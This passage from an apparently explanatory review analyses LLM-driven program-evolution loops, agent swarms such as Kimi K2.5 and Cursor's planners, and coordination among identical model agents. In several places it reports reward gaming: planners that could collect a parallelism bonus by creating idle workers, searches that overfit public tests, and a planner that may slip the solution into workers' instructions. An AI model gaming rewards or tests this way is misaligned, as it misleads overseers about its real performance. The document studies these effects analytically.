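Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six, with two ties in each case. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget. The clearest exception was the sphere problem, where AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to construct an answer to this problem from scratch instead of extending a known one.

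Circle packing was one of the problems on which ShinkaEvolve did best, but even there the loop may have done no more than select the best of its samples. None of 2,000 independent samples, including some drawn beyond the $20 budget, matched its packing. At 95 percent confidence, the packing therefore represents at least 9.4 bits of optimization relative to the model's own output. Keeping the best of 800 independent samples would give 10.5 bits on average, so with only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, a result of this size doesn't show that the loop did more than select.

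Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit, but independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. Earlier programs therefore seem to give the model useful information, even when the loop picks them at random.

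### Why ShinkaEvolve's own tests favoured its loop

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) had reached a different conclusion after comparing three ways of choosing the parent program. Hill climbing always chose the best program so far. Weighted selection favoured programs with high scores and few offspring. A baseline called Best-of-N always edited the initial program and gave the model no feedback. On circle packing, weighted selection did best, hill climbing improved quickly and then levelled off, and Best-of-N did worst.

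Random sampling means different things in the two studies. In Best-of-N, every sample is an edit of the same starting program, and many edits leave most of that program in place. In Gideoni and colleagues' study, the model writes a complete program from a description of the task, so the samples can differ much more. Keeping the best of 100 samples counts as 7.5 bits of optimization in both cases, but the baselines differ, and a program in the top 1 percent of edits to a crude program may still perform poorly. Both results can therefore be right. A system that works by editing needs a good way to choose what to edit, but it may not need one if it writes new programs instead.

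The prompt also differed. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and suggestions such as placing circles at the corners and edges. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with each prompt, it found its best packing in all three runs with the default prompt and in one run with a minimal prompt. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the default prompt's favour about one time in five. The two simple methods did worse with the default prompt than with the minimal one, reaching 2.626 and 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints corrected mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tended to make. If so, the value of the hints depends on the loop that uses them, much as the value of a plan depended on the worker in the role swaps.

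*CodeEvolve* (2025) also reports that, with an open 30-billion-parameter model, its full loop beat a version without evolution. That version repeatedly prompted the model with the same initial solution, as Best-of-N does. On circle packing, showing the model other programs as inspiration was enough to beat AlphaEvolve's result, but following a single line of descent more deeply was not. This is consistent with the success of sequential sampling, which also shows the model other programs.

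An evolutionary loop has also beaten independent sampling from a task description. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write programs that divide a 5G cell's capacity among competing services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals.

| Method | Average score in new simulated conditions |
|---|---|
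| Independent sampling | 0.158 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 |
| Rule written by an expert | 0.613 |
| Evolution starting from the expert's rule | 0.677 |

Evolution doubled the score of independent sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. A loop may be most useful when, as here, the model is weak and the task unfamiliar, so first drafts are poor but can be improved. Still, the expert's rule was worth more than the whole search from scratch. The rule included a formula, missing from the task description, that relates signal quality to data rate.

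The researchers found that one number in an evolved program made it overestimate data rates fivefold. Under the conditions used for the search, correcting that number raised the program's worst score from 0.32 to 0.73. The loop had kept this program as the best of its run without finding the correction.

These loops seem to accumulate only a few improvements per run. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analyses 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four systems. The best program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most of the remaining iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to the algorithm's structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines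 the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

### Optimization in the search space

Changing the problem's formulation gave a much larger improvement. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, and the aim is to find a function that gives as low a number as possible. In the usual formulation, the search adjusts three coefficients of a polynomial. AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, which is probably close to the best that three coefficients allow. Gideoni and colleagues then added coefficients and rescaled the polynomials to make them easier to compute with. With the same $20, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large.

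The original formulation already contained a lot of optimization. The mathematicians who devised it had shown that every function of this form meets the inequality's conditions if its coefficients satisfy one simple equation, so the search never had to sample functions that break the conditions. Measuring only the model and the loop would leave out this contribution, just as counting only information about the code left out the 28.9 bits in the hidden grouping of the lock's switches.

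This was the only problem where Gideoni and colleagues widened the search space. On three others they narrowed it, for example by limiting the radius of each circle to 0.1, and every method got a worse result. This shows that narrowing the space can worsen results, but not that widening it will usually help, because a wider space also contains more bad programs.

People make many such choices before a run. Novikov and colleagues explain that AlphaEvolve can evolve a solution directly, a function that constructs it, or an algorithm that searches for it, and that the best choice depends on the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. According to *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), a single script with no database of past programs broke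 ten records for $28. But the script started from a solver that already used standard optimization methods and calculated the best radii for any arrangement of centres.

Useful information can also enter during the run. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), a system that relied only on the model's knowledge raised its score on a molecular prediction task from 0.791 to 0.797. A version that also searched the research literature reached 0.815. In *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026), part of the gain came from a scorer that reported more measurements to the model.

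### When the scorer is wrong

The bits gained by selection measure improvement on the scorer's ranking, which may differ from what people want. Gideoni and colleagues used several systems to design workflows for answering competition mathematics questions with a small model. The systems tested each workflow three times on each of 30 questions and kept the most accurate one. On the next year's questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 percent, compared with about 5 percent for a simple majority vote among the model's answers. The majority vote was also more accurate on those questions than every workflow the systems had found.

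Much of the winning workflows' advantage had been luck. If scores are normally distributed and the random variation between tests is as large as the real variation between candidates, half of the winner's expected lead disappears when it is tested again. Choosing the winner from more samples then increases both its expected quality and the amount by which luck is expected to inflate its score.

A search can also overfit the tests it uses. Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden tests to rescore programs for programming contest problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's search gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its score on the public tests rose.

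### Quantum codes and a genetic algorithm

Most of these experiments keep the language model and change the loop around it. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) also replaced the language model with a conventional genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the better results.

The search was for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A code stores k logical qubits in n physical ones. Its distance d is the smallest number of physical qubits on which errors can change the stored information without being detected. A good code has both a high k and a high d, but raising one tends to lower the other.

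A pair of polynomials on a two-dimensional grid defines each code. The language models edited a Python program that generates these pairs for a grid of any size, rather than choosing the polynomials directly. One line of the program, such as an instruction to use a third of the grid's length as an exponent, could therefore produce codes on many grids at once.

For the main comparison, the researchers added up the highest k that each method found on each of eight grids. They left out distance because their estimates of it had been unreliable.

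| Method | What it changes | Codes evaluated | Total of highest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Exponents | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | Exponents | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm | Generating program | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Starting program, unedited | Nothing | 21,962 | 276 |
| Language model, first campaign | Generating program | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language models, second campaign | Generating program | 15,690 | 464 |
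| Language models, third campaign | Generating program | 49,699 | 704 |

The genetic algorithm scored much higher when it changed the generating program instead of the exponents, even though it used less than a fifth as many evaluations. Its edits altered numbers and loop limits, or copied, deleted and rearranged blocks of code, which required no understanding of quantum codes. It scored more than twice as high as the language models' second campaign, with a similar number of evaluations. By this measure, people's choice of representation mattered more than having a language model make the edits.

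But a method can get a high total with useless codes. The maximum k is n/2, so the highest possible total for these eight grids is 1,080. The genetic algorithm reached 96 percent of that, yet every code it found had a distance of at most 2, which is too low to correct even one error.

Measures that include distance favour the language models. The researchers' figure of merit, kd²/n, can't exceed 2 for codes with a distance of 2 and the maximum k. The genetic algorithm that changed exponents reached at most 4.0 on the two grids where it found better distances. The language models found codes with a distance of 12 and a figure of merit of 8.0, or 12.0 counting one that turned out to be two copies of a known code side by side. However, they found nothing useful on the two grids where the genetic algorithm reached 4.0.

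This doesn't show that a language model is needed to find codes with a high distance. The genetic algorithm that edited programs received no feedback about distance, so it maximized the only thing its scorer rewarded. The first language-model campaign received distance feedback, which was often wrong, and evaluated fifteen times as many codes. The researchers' starting program also contained the pattern behind all the codes with a distance of 6 or more in the first three campaigns. A fairer test would give the genetic algorithm the same starting program, number of evaluations and distance feedback as the language model.

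### How much search a representation can carry

The language model's largest single improvement in the first campaign came when it tried polynomials that each use only one variable. On a 15 by 12 grid, there are about 900 billion possible pairs of three-term polynomials, but only 5,005 pairs of this kind. Choosing to look only at those pairs narrows the search by 27.4 bits. A simple program could supply the remaining 12.3 bits by checking all 5,005 pairs, without selecting anything along the way.

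It is hard to say where those 27.4 bits came from. The prompt didn't mention this family of codes, but mathematicians already knew of it, so the model may have learned it in training. The feedback also pointed toward it, because the best code so far had used separate variables. The family was a poor choice, since all its codes had a distance of 2 or 4. For one of them, the usual method of estimating distance gave 24 after 150,000 trials, although the true value was 2. In later campaigns, the researchers added exact distance calculations to the loop and allowed other kinds of polynomial. The models then found a code with k = 50 and a distance of 8, but the researchers had changed too many things at once to tell which change helped.

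We can't divide the genetic algorithm's 1,037 between the algorithm and the representation either, because a Shapley calculation would also need a random search over generating programs, which the researchers didn't run. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes that kind of control for a different system, which builds programs in layers under strict rules about which parts fit together. Replacing the scored search with random choices, while keeping the rules, cut the share of programs with more than 70 percent accuracy from 45 percent to 2 percent. Scoring made such a program about 22 times more likely, a gain of 4.5 bits. This comparison doesn't measure the contribution of the rules, because both versions used them.

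In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave even more of the search to the representation and the algorithm. Their system designs neural networks, which it represents as trees of reusable modules taken from existing code. The algorithm chooses what kind of change to make and often where to make it, based on which kinds of change have worked before. A language model then fills in the details. In their tests, relying less on the language model led to better networks. They attribute this to the model's tendency to produce designs that were common in its training data. In this system the planner is a conventional algorithm and the worker is the language model, but people had already done part of the search when they wrote the modules.

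## Agent swarms in which only the planner is trained

In most of the program-search loops, a fixed procedure decided what the language model would work on next. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead trained a language model to make these decisions. Its Kimi K2.5 model can act as the planner of a swarm, creating workers and giving them tasks to do in parallel. The swarm can have up to 100 workers and take up to 1,500 steps, according to Moonshot AI's January 2026 announcement, *Kimi K2.5*. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the training.

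The planner has one tool that creates a worker with a name and a set of instructions, and another that sends a worker a task. It can also search the web and run code itself. Each worker keeps its own record of what it has tried and sends back a single message when it finishes.

In one example, a user supplied 24 hours of video game recordings and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The planner created 32 workers to analyse the recordings and later nine more to cut out clips. Finding this division took little search, because the recordings were already in 32 files and the planner had standing instructions to use parallel workers for large videos.

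### Why the workers stayed frozen

Swarm training changed only the planner's weights. The workers were fixed versions of the model saved earlier in its training, and the training process treated their replies as part of the environment, like the text of a web page.

The Kimi Team give two reasons for training only the planner. First, it is hard to assign credit, because whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which workers did their jobs well. If the workers also learned from the final score, training could reinforce a worker's mistake because another worker happened to correct it. Second, training both roles together is unstable, presumably because each would have to adapt while the other keeps changing.

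However, to save computing power, the Kimi Team trained the planner with small workers first and then switched to larger ones.

The planner makes several attempts at each practice task, and training makes its choices in the attempts with above-average reward more likely. Because the workers are frozen, the attempts differ only because of the planner's choices and luck. The planner can therefore learn which kinds of subtask these workers handle well, as the planner in Zenkner and colleagues' experiment did.

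### The reward and the critical steps

The reward for an attempt has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The Kimi Team added r_parallel, a bonus for creating workers, because planners tended to settle into doing everything themselves. But a planner can collect that bonus by creating many workers with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that workers complete. That term, like the similar bonus in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, can reward easy and useless subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so only r_perf counts by the end.

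The Kimi Team also limited the length of each attempt in critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when workers run side by side. An attempt consists of stages. In each stage, the planner either uses a tool or starts a group of workers, and the stage lasts as long as its slowest worker:

critical steps = Σ over stages (planner's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

Suppose a task requires 60 web searches, and starting a group of workers takes the planner one step.

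| What the planner does | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Makes all 60 searches itself | 60 | 60 |
| Gives all 60 to one worker and a trivial one-step task to each of five others | 61 | 66 |
| Gives 40 to one worker and 4 to each of five others | 41 | 61 |
| Gives 10 to each of six workers | 11 | 61 |
| Gives the same six sets of 10 to twelve workers, so that each search happens twice | 11 | 121 |

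Pretended parallel work, as in the second row, saves no time. A planner that relies on it will use up its allowance on a long task before it has an answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, slightly overstates the measure's effect in describing it as penalizing pseudo-parallelism, because the five idle workers add no critical steps and neither does the duplicated work in the last row. Critical steps measure time, so finding out how much searching took place requires counting total steps as well.

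The training tasks also pushed the planner toward parallel work. The Kimi Team wrote many of them so that a single agent would have trouble finishing within its limits, though the prompts never told the planner to use workers. The planner's habits therefore come partly from the team's choice of tasks.

### Gains over a single agent

The Kimi Team compared the swarm with K2.5 working alone on three sets of tasks.

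| Task set | Single agent | Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web) | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch (large tables to fill in from the web) | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's own swarm tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster, with the largest saving at the highest score.

The same report shows that most of the 17.8-point BrowseComp gain is possible without a swarm. The single agent that scored 60.6 failed any question on which it ran out of room for its notes and search results. When the Kimi Team let it discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, which is 14.3 points higher and only 3.5 below the swarm. Much of the benefit of having many workers may be that each one starts with an empty memory.

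Later models fit this explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reports that K2.6, from April 2026, scored 86.3 on BrowseComp as a swarm and 83.2 as a single agent that could discard its history. K3, from July, can hold a million tokens in its context, about four times as many as K2.5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that it scored 90.4 without discarding anything, in a run the company doesn't describe as a swarm.

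K2.6 raised the limits to 300 workers and 4,000 steps. It also came with a preview of Claw Groups, in which people can join the swarm and users can add agents that run on any model, so the planner may have to direct workers unlike any it encountered in training. If an agent stalls, the planner gives its task to another agent or writes new subtasks. This adds some selection during the run, since the planner drops attempts that aren't working. The survey treats the higher limits as product information, not as a reproducible claim about training.

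The swarm now runs on K3, and Moonshot AI's undated help page *Agent Swarm* still describes the method as freezing the workers and training only the planner. The page gives BrowseComp scores of 15.9 for a single agent and 33.3 for a swarm, far below those in the technical report, and doesn't explain the difference.

### Training the planner while the workers search

Training only the planner doesn't imply that the planner does the optimizing, as the lock with four dials shows. Suppose an untrained planner picks a dial at random for each of the four workers. All four dials get a worker in only 24 of the 256 possible assignments. Including the times when any dials without a worker happen to be at the right setting, the lock opens about 11 percent of the time.

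Training reinforces the attempts that open the lock, until the planner always gives each worker a different dial and the lock opens every time. This makes success nine times as likely, a gain of 3.2 bits. The whole gain comes from the planner's training, because nothing else changed. Yet the workers still find all 20 bits of the code during each run, as they did in the role-swap example.

The Kimi swarm probably works in a similar way. On BrowseComp, the planner could take at most 15 steps, while each worker could make up to 100 tool calls, so ten workers could make a thousand. These are limits, not actual counts, but they allow the workers to do far more searching than the planner. The workers' skill at searching came from the training they received before the Kimi Team froze them.

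Several experiments could separate these contributions.

| Change | Keep the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the trained planner with its version from before swarm training | Workers, tools and limits | The planner's swarm training, given these workers |
| Replace the workers with an earlier version | Planner, tools and limits | The workers' own later training |
| Cut each worker's tool calls from 100 to 1 | Both models | The workers' search during the run |
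| Change the facts in the documents | Everything else | Whether the planner's instructions depend on the answer |

The first experiment tests the training most directly, but it has two complications. First, an untrained planner may create no workers, and then the experiment only compares a swarm with a single agent again. Requiring both planners to use workers would be fairer. Second, the technical report describes the workers in its tests as based on K2.5. If they were copies of the finished model, they had also received the planner's training, and the investigator would have to keep the same workers when swapping the planner.

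The comparison with a single agent can't replace this experiment, because it changes the training, the number of agents and the amount of searching at once. The training curve in the report is a closer substitute, since it shows accuracy and parallel work rising together while the planner learned. But the workers became larger at some point in training, so if the curve covers that change, some of the rise may be due to the larger workers.

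An experiment can also isolate the planner's choices during a run. *SwarmResearch* (2026) includes a test in which the planner can only choose which earlier program a worker should improve next. It can't write instructions or suggest ideas. Each of the 60 rounds adds one program, so every choice is among at most 60 programs and carries less than 6 bits. Any advantage over a fixed rule for choosing would have to come from these choices. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner because MiniMax-M2.5, their worker model, had trouble even with this restricted role.

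### Ten planners with the same pool of workers

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better controlled evidence on planners. It tested ten models as planner on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. All the planners used the same harness and could choose from the same six cheaper models as workers. The planner could not use tools or submit its own answer, and the harness hid part of the task from it.

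| Planner | Average of all eight | Mathematics | Finding the cause of a software failure | Treasure hunt | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 83.0 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 60.0 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 31.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 57.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| Best worker model alone, for each column | 24.4 | 31.6 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

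The best planner's average score is twice the worst one's. When Gao and colleagues repeated some of the tests five times, the scores usually varied by only 1 or 2 points, so the gap isn't noise. But it reflects more than how well the planners divide tasks, because each planner also chose which of the six models to use for each subtask, and two planners could end up with quite different teams.

Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten in SwarmBench, despite its swarm training. But it came second on the treasure hunt, where the planner sends scouts and carriers around a hidden map, and on finding the causes of software failures. Its most surprising result was its score of 12.1 on wide search. Gao and colleagues took those examples from WideSearch, where Moonshot's swarm scored 79.0 by the same measure.

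Part of the drop must come from the harness and the weaker workers, since even GPT-5.4 scored only 38.7. But K2.5 also scored well below other planners under the same conditions. It may have learned to direct copies of itself through Moonshot's own tools, and that skill may not carry over to other workers. Running it in the SwarmBench harness with K2.5 workers would test this.

The mathematics scores suggest a different problem, which is that the planner may be doing the workers' job. Qwen3-30B was the worst planner overall but the third best at mathematics, where it more than doubled the best worker's score. The planner sees more of the problem in mathematics than in any of the other seven tasks. A planner that is good at mathematics could solve much of the problem and put the solution into a worker's instructions, even though it isn't allowed to submit an answer. It would then resemble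 the planner that already had the lock's code. An investigator could check how much of the solution the instructions contain.

Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time, with a moderate number of workers running at once. K2.5 ran more workers at once than any other planner but saved less time. Gao and colleagues measured the saving by dividing the total time of all model and tool calls by the time the task took from start to finish. If ten workers all do the same search, this measure counts it as a tenfold saving, although a single worker would have finished just as soon. Measuring critical steps avoids this flaw.

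A swarm also spends more than a single agent, which could explain its better results. Gao and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 by letting it revise its work alone until it had spent as much as the swarm it directed. On writing long surveys, Haiku scored 26.2 alone, 31.3 alone with the larger budget, and 40.5 as the swarm's planner. The swarm also did better on two of the other three tasks in this test. Its workers could include models other than Haiku, so dividing the work may not have been its only advantage.

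### Experience written down instead of trained in

Gao and colleagues then improved the planners without changing any weights. They had a language model read records of earlier runs and write notes on useful ways to organize a task, practical tricks, and what each worker model was good at. They put these notes in the planner's prompt. With GPT-5.4 as planner, the score for finding the causes of software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4, and the score for long surveys rose from 48.2 to 54.7.

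This is close to the first experiment in the table above because it compares a planner with and without experience, using the same pool of workers. Of the three kinds of notes, removing those about the workers lowered scores the most, by an average of 2.5 points. Much of what a planner gains from experience may therefore be knowledge of its workers. In the Kimi swarm, the equivalent knowledge would be in the planner's weights.

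GPT-5.4's notes also helped other planners in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. The notes were less useful for a different kind of task from the one they came from. With Haiku as planner, notes from wide-search tasks raised the wide-search score from 19.1 to 23.6, but notes from tasks that involved reading many documents lowered it to 11.4. The notes came from runs on SwarmBench itself, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with its tasks.

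### Cursor's planners and workers

People at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, worked out the structure of an agent swarm by trial and error. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of agents came to work on one project in January 2026.

At first, Cursor gave all the agents equal rank and had them claim tasks from a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. They held the locks for so long that twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Cursor replaced the locks with a rule that rejected an agent's change if the file had been altered since the agent last read it. That worked better, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went long periods without progress.

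Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, sometimes starting more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed a task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems. Cursor also tried an integrator, which checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

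In the largest demonstration, the agents ran for nearly a week and wrote a web browser from scratch, producing more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. In another project, they spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. That code still needed careful review. The line counts show that a swarm can keep working for a long time, but they are weak evidence of the code's quality.

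Lin's post is a company's account of its own system and contains no controlled comparisons. The successful design introduced planners, a judge and fresh starts together, so we can't tell how much the planners alone contributed. Lin also says that the prompts mattered more than the models or the harness. A useful control would be to give the equal-rank agents the planners' task list and have an ordinary program assign the tasks at random. If the agents then completed the hard tasks, they had needed the work to be assigned, and a planner's judgement about who should do what would explain little of the success.

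Cursor's staff selected this structure by trying several arrangements and keeping the ones that seemed to work, not by training a model or during a run. In a follow-up post, Cursor explains that it later removed the judge too, because the agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. An ablation of the finished swarm would not measure this selection, because every version tested would still have the structure that people had chosen.

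Cursor's later swarm uses leading models as planners and cheaper ones for most of the coding. According to The Decoder, the company attributes the swarm's ability to scale more to dividing context than to working in parallel, since planners don't have to keep track of the code and workers don't have to keep track of the plan. The same benefit seems to account for much of the Kimi swarm's gain on BrowseComp.

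## A group guessing game with no planner

Cursor gave up on agents of equal rank because they avoided the hard tasks. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a much simpler experiment to test how well language models coordinate when they have no planner and can't send messages. Ten copies of a model play a guessing game in which each names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, all the agents learn whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents are playing. Riedl wanted to find out whether such a group ever acts as more than ten separate guessers.

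### Why identical agents get stuck

A single player would do best with binary search, which means always guessing the middle of the remaining range. Suppose the target is 73 and all ten agents do this. They all say 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. Then they say 12 (120, too high), 6 (60, too low), 9 (90, too high), 7 (70, too low) and 8 (80, too high). Each agent now has evidence that 7 is too low and 8 is too high, and there is no whole number in between. As long as all ten say the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so it can never be 73.

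To reach 73, three agents could say 8 while the other seven say 7, but no agent can learn from the feedback which number to choose. When Riedl simulated groups of simple binary searchers, they generally succeeded only if the target was divisible by the group size. With GPT-4.1, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent. Raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) from 0 to 1 raised the odds by about 50 percent, presumably because randomness stops the agents from all choosing the same number.

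People solve the problem partly by keeping their numbers unchanged. Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, introduced the game with human groups of 2 to 17 and targets from 51 to 100. In large groups, fewer people changed their number each round, and groups whose members differed more in how strongly they reacted found the target sooner. In the extreme case, if nine players choose numbers that add up to 50 and never change them, the tenth can use binary search to reach any target from 51 to 100 within six rounds.

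Language models rarely keep the same number from one round to the next. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares several models with the human data, including games in which players were also told the size of the error. In those games, human groups corrected about 77 percent of the error in the next round on average, while the models corrected about 139 percent and so overshot. In the large human groups, 19 percent of players kept one number for a whole game, which no model ever did. When Maini and colleagues trained a model to keep its number more often, groups that did so some of the time often solved more games than groups that always changed their numbers or almost never changed them.

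### Information that no agent carries alone

Riedl's tests use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

A fair coin flip X carries 1 bit of information about Y if Y is a copy of X, and 0 bits if the two are independent.

With two sources, we can also ask how the information is spread between them. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided it into four parts: the information unique to each source (two parts), the redundant information that both carry, and the synergistic information available only from both together.

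| What we want to predict | First coin alone | Second coin alone | Both coins | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the first coin landed | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique |
| How both landed, if they are glued together | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Whether two separate coins match | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

In the last row, seeing one coin leaves the chance of a match at one half, but seeing both shows whether they match. (This is the "exclusive or" of logic.) We can calculate synergy from a record of the parts working together, without removing any of them as we did to find the interaction term in the lock example.

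Most cases mix the four kinds, and then the division needs an extra assumption. We can measure three quantities:

I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

These are three equations with four unknowns, so one of the unknowns needs its own formula. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each possible outcome, then averaging over the outcomes. Riedl used this formula for the main analysis.

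### Three tests and two kinds of shuffling

Riedl's tests apply these ideas to predictions from one round to the next. Riedl first subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess. For a target of 73, the equal share is 7.3, so a guess of 8 becomes +0.7. Riedl then sorted these differences into two bins, high and low.

The pairwise test measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting both of their next guesses. The group's score is the median across all 45 pairs of its ten agents.

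The whole-minus-parts test comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*. It compares how well the whole group predicts its own future with how well the individual agents do:

S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error (its total minus the target) and Xₖ is agent k's guess. For example, suppose ten coins land at random each round, except that the number of heads stays even if it starts even and odd if it starts odd. If V is whether that number is even, V predicts its own next value perfectly and no single coin predicts it at all, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If instead ten agents are exact copies of one another and the error is still perfectly predictable, each agent predicts it as well as the group does, and the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. A negative score therefore doesn't rule out synergy, because the formula can subtract the same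 bit many times.

The triplet test measures how much three agents together reveal about the group's next error, a quantity called I₃. It then subtracts what the best pair among the three reveals:

G₃ = I₃ − (the most that any two of the three reveal)

A positive G₃ means that the third agent adds something.

All these quantities are prone to false positives, because short records contain accidental patterns. Over 20 rounds, three agents unrelated to the group's error would appear to carry about a quarter of a bit of information about it. Riedl therefore compared the real records with shuffled ones. One kind of shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which preserves every total but destroys any stable roles. The other rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which keeps each round's guesses together but disrupts the sequence. The corrected score is the real score minus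 the median shuffled score. Riedl also removed steady trends, because agents that all drift downward can look coordinated. In some checks, Riedl subtracted the behaviour of the simple binary searchers as well.

### Three prompts and their results

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and told every agent to use binary search, the strategy that gets identical agents stuck. The persona prompt added a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the persona and told agents to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guess to complement the group.

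| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-minus-parts score above zero after correction | p = 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.02 |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p = 10⁻¹⁴) |
| Third agent adds to the best pair | Slightly (p = 0.03) | No | No |

The whole-minus-parts result is weaker than it looks from its p-values. Only about 3.5 percent of the groups individually passed the test at the 5 percent level, no more than chance would produce. The evidence is a small shift across hundreds of groups, with a median of 0.07 bits after removing trends.

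The third prompt had the clearest effect. Agents' guesses predicted where the group was heading, and more groups had agents that differed in stable ways, such as some consistently guessing lower than others. But adding a third agent to the best pair didn't improve the prediction, so the agents' predictive information was mostly redundant. Riedl attributes this to the agents aligning themselves with the shared feedback rather than forming more complicated relationships with one another.

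Even so, the three prompts did not produce significantly different success rates. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). An extra unit of redundancy multiplied the effect of synergy on the odds of success by e^0.24, or 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs redundancy to keep its members aimed at the same target and synergy so that they do different things to reach it.

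Groups that fail play for longer, which gives them more time to develop patterns and could bias the analysis toward making synergy look harmful. To correct for this, Riedl measured both quantities in the first ten rounds only, and used statistical weights to allow for the 23 percent of groups that had already finished. The correction is sensible, but the result is still one interaction in one game, with a modest p-value.

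Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models.

| Success rate (%) | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

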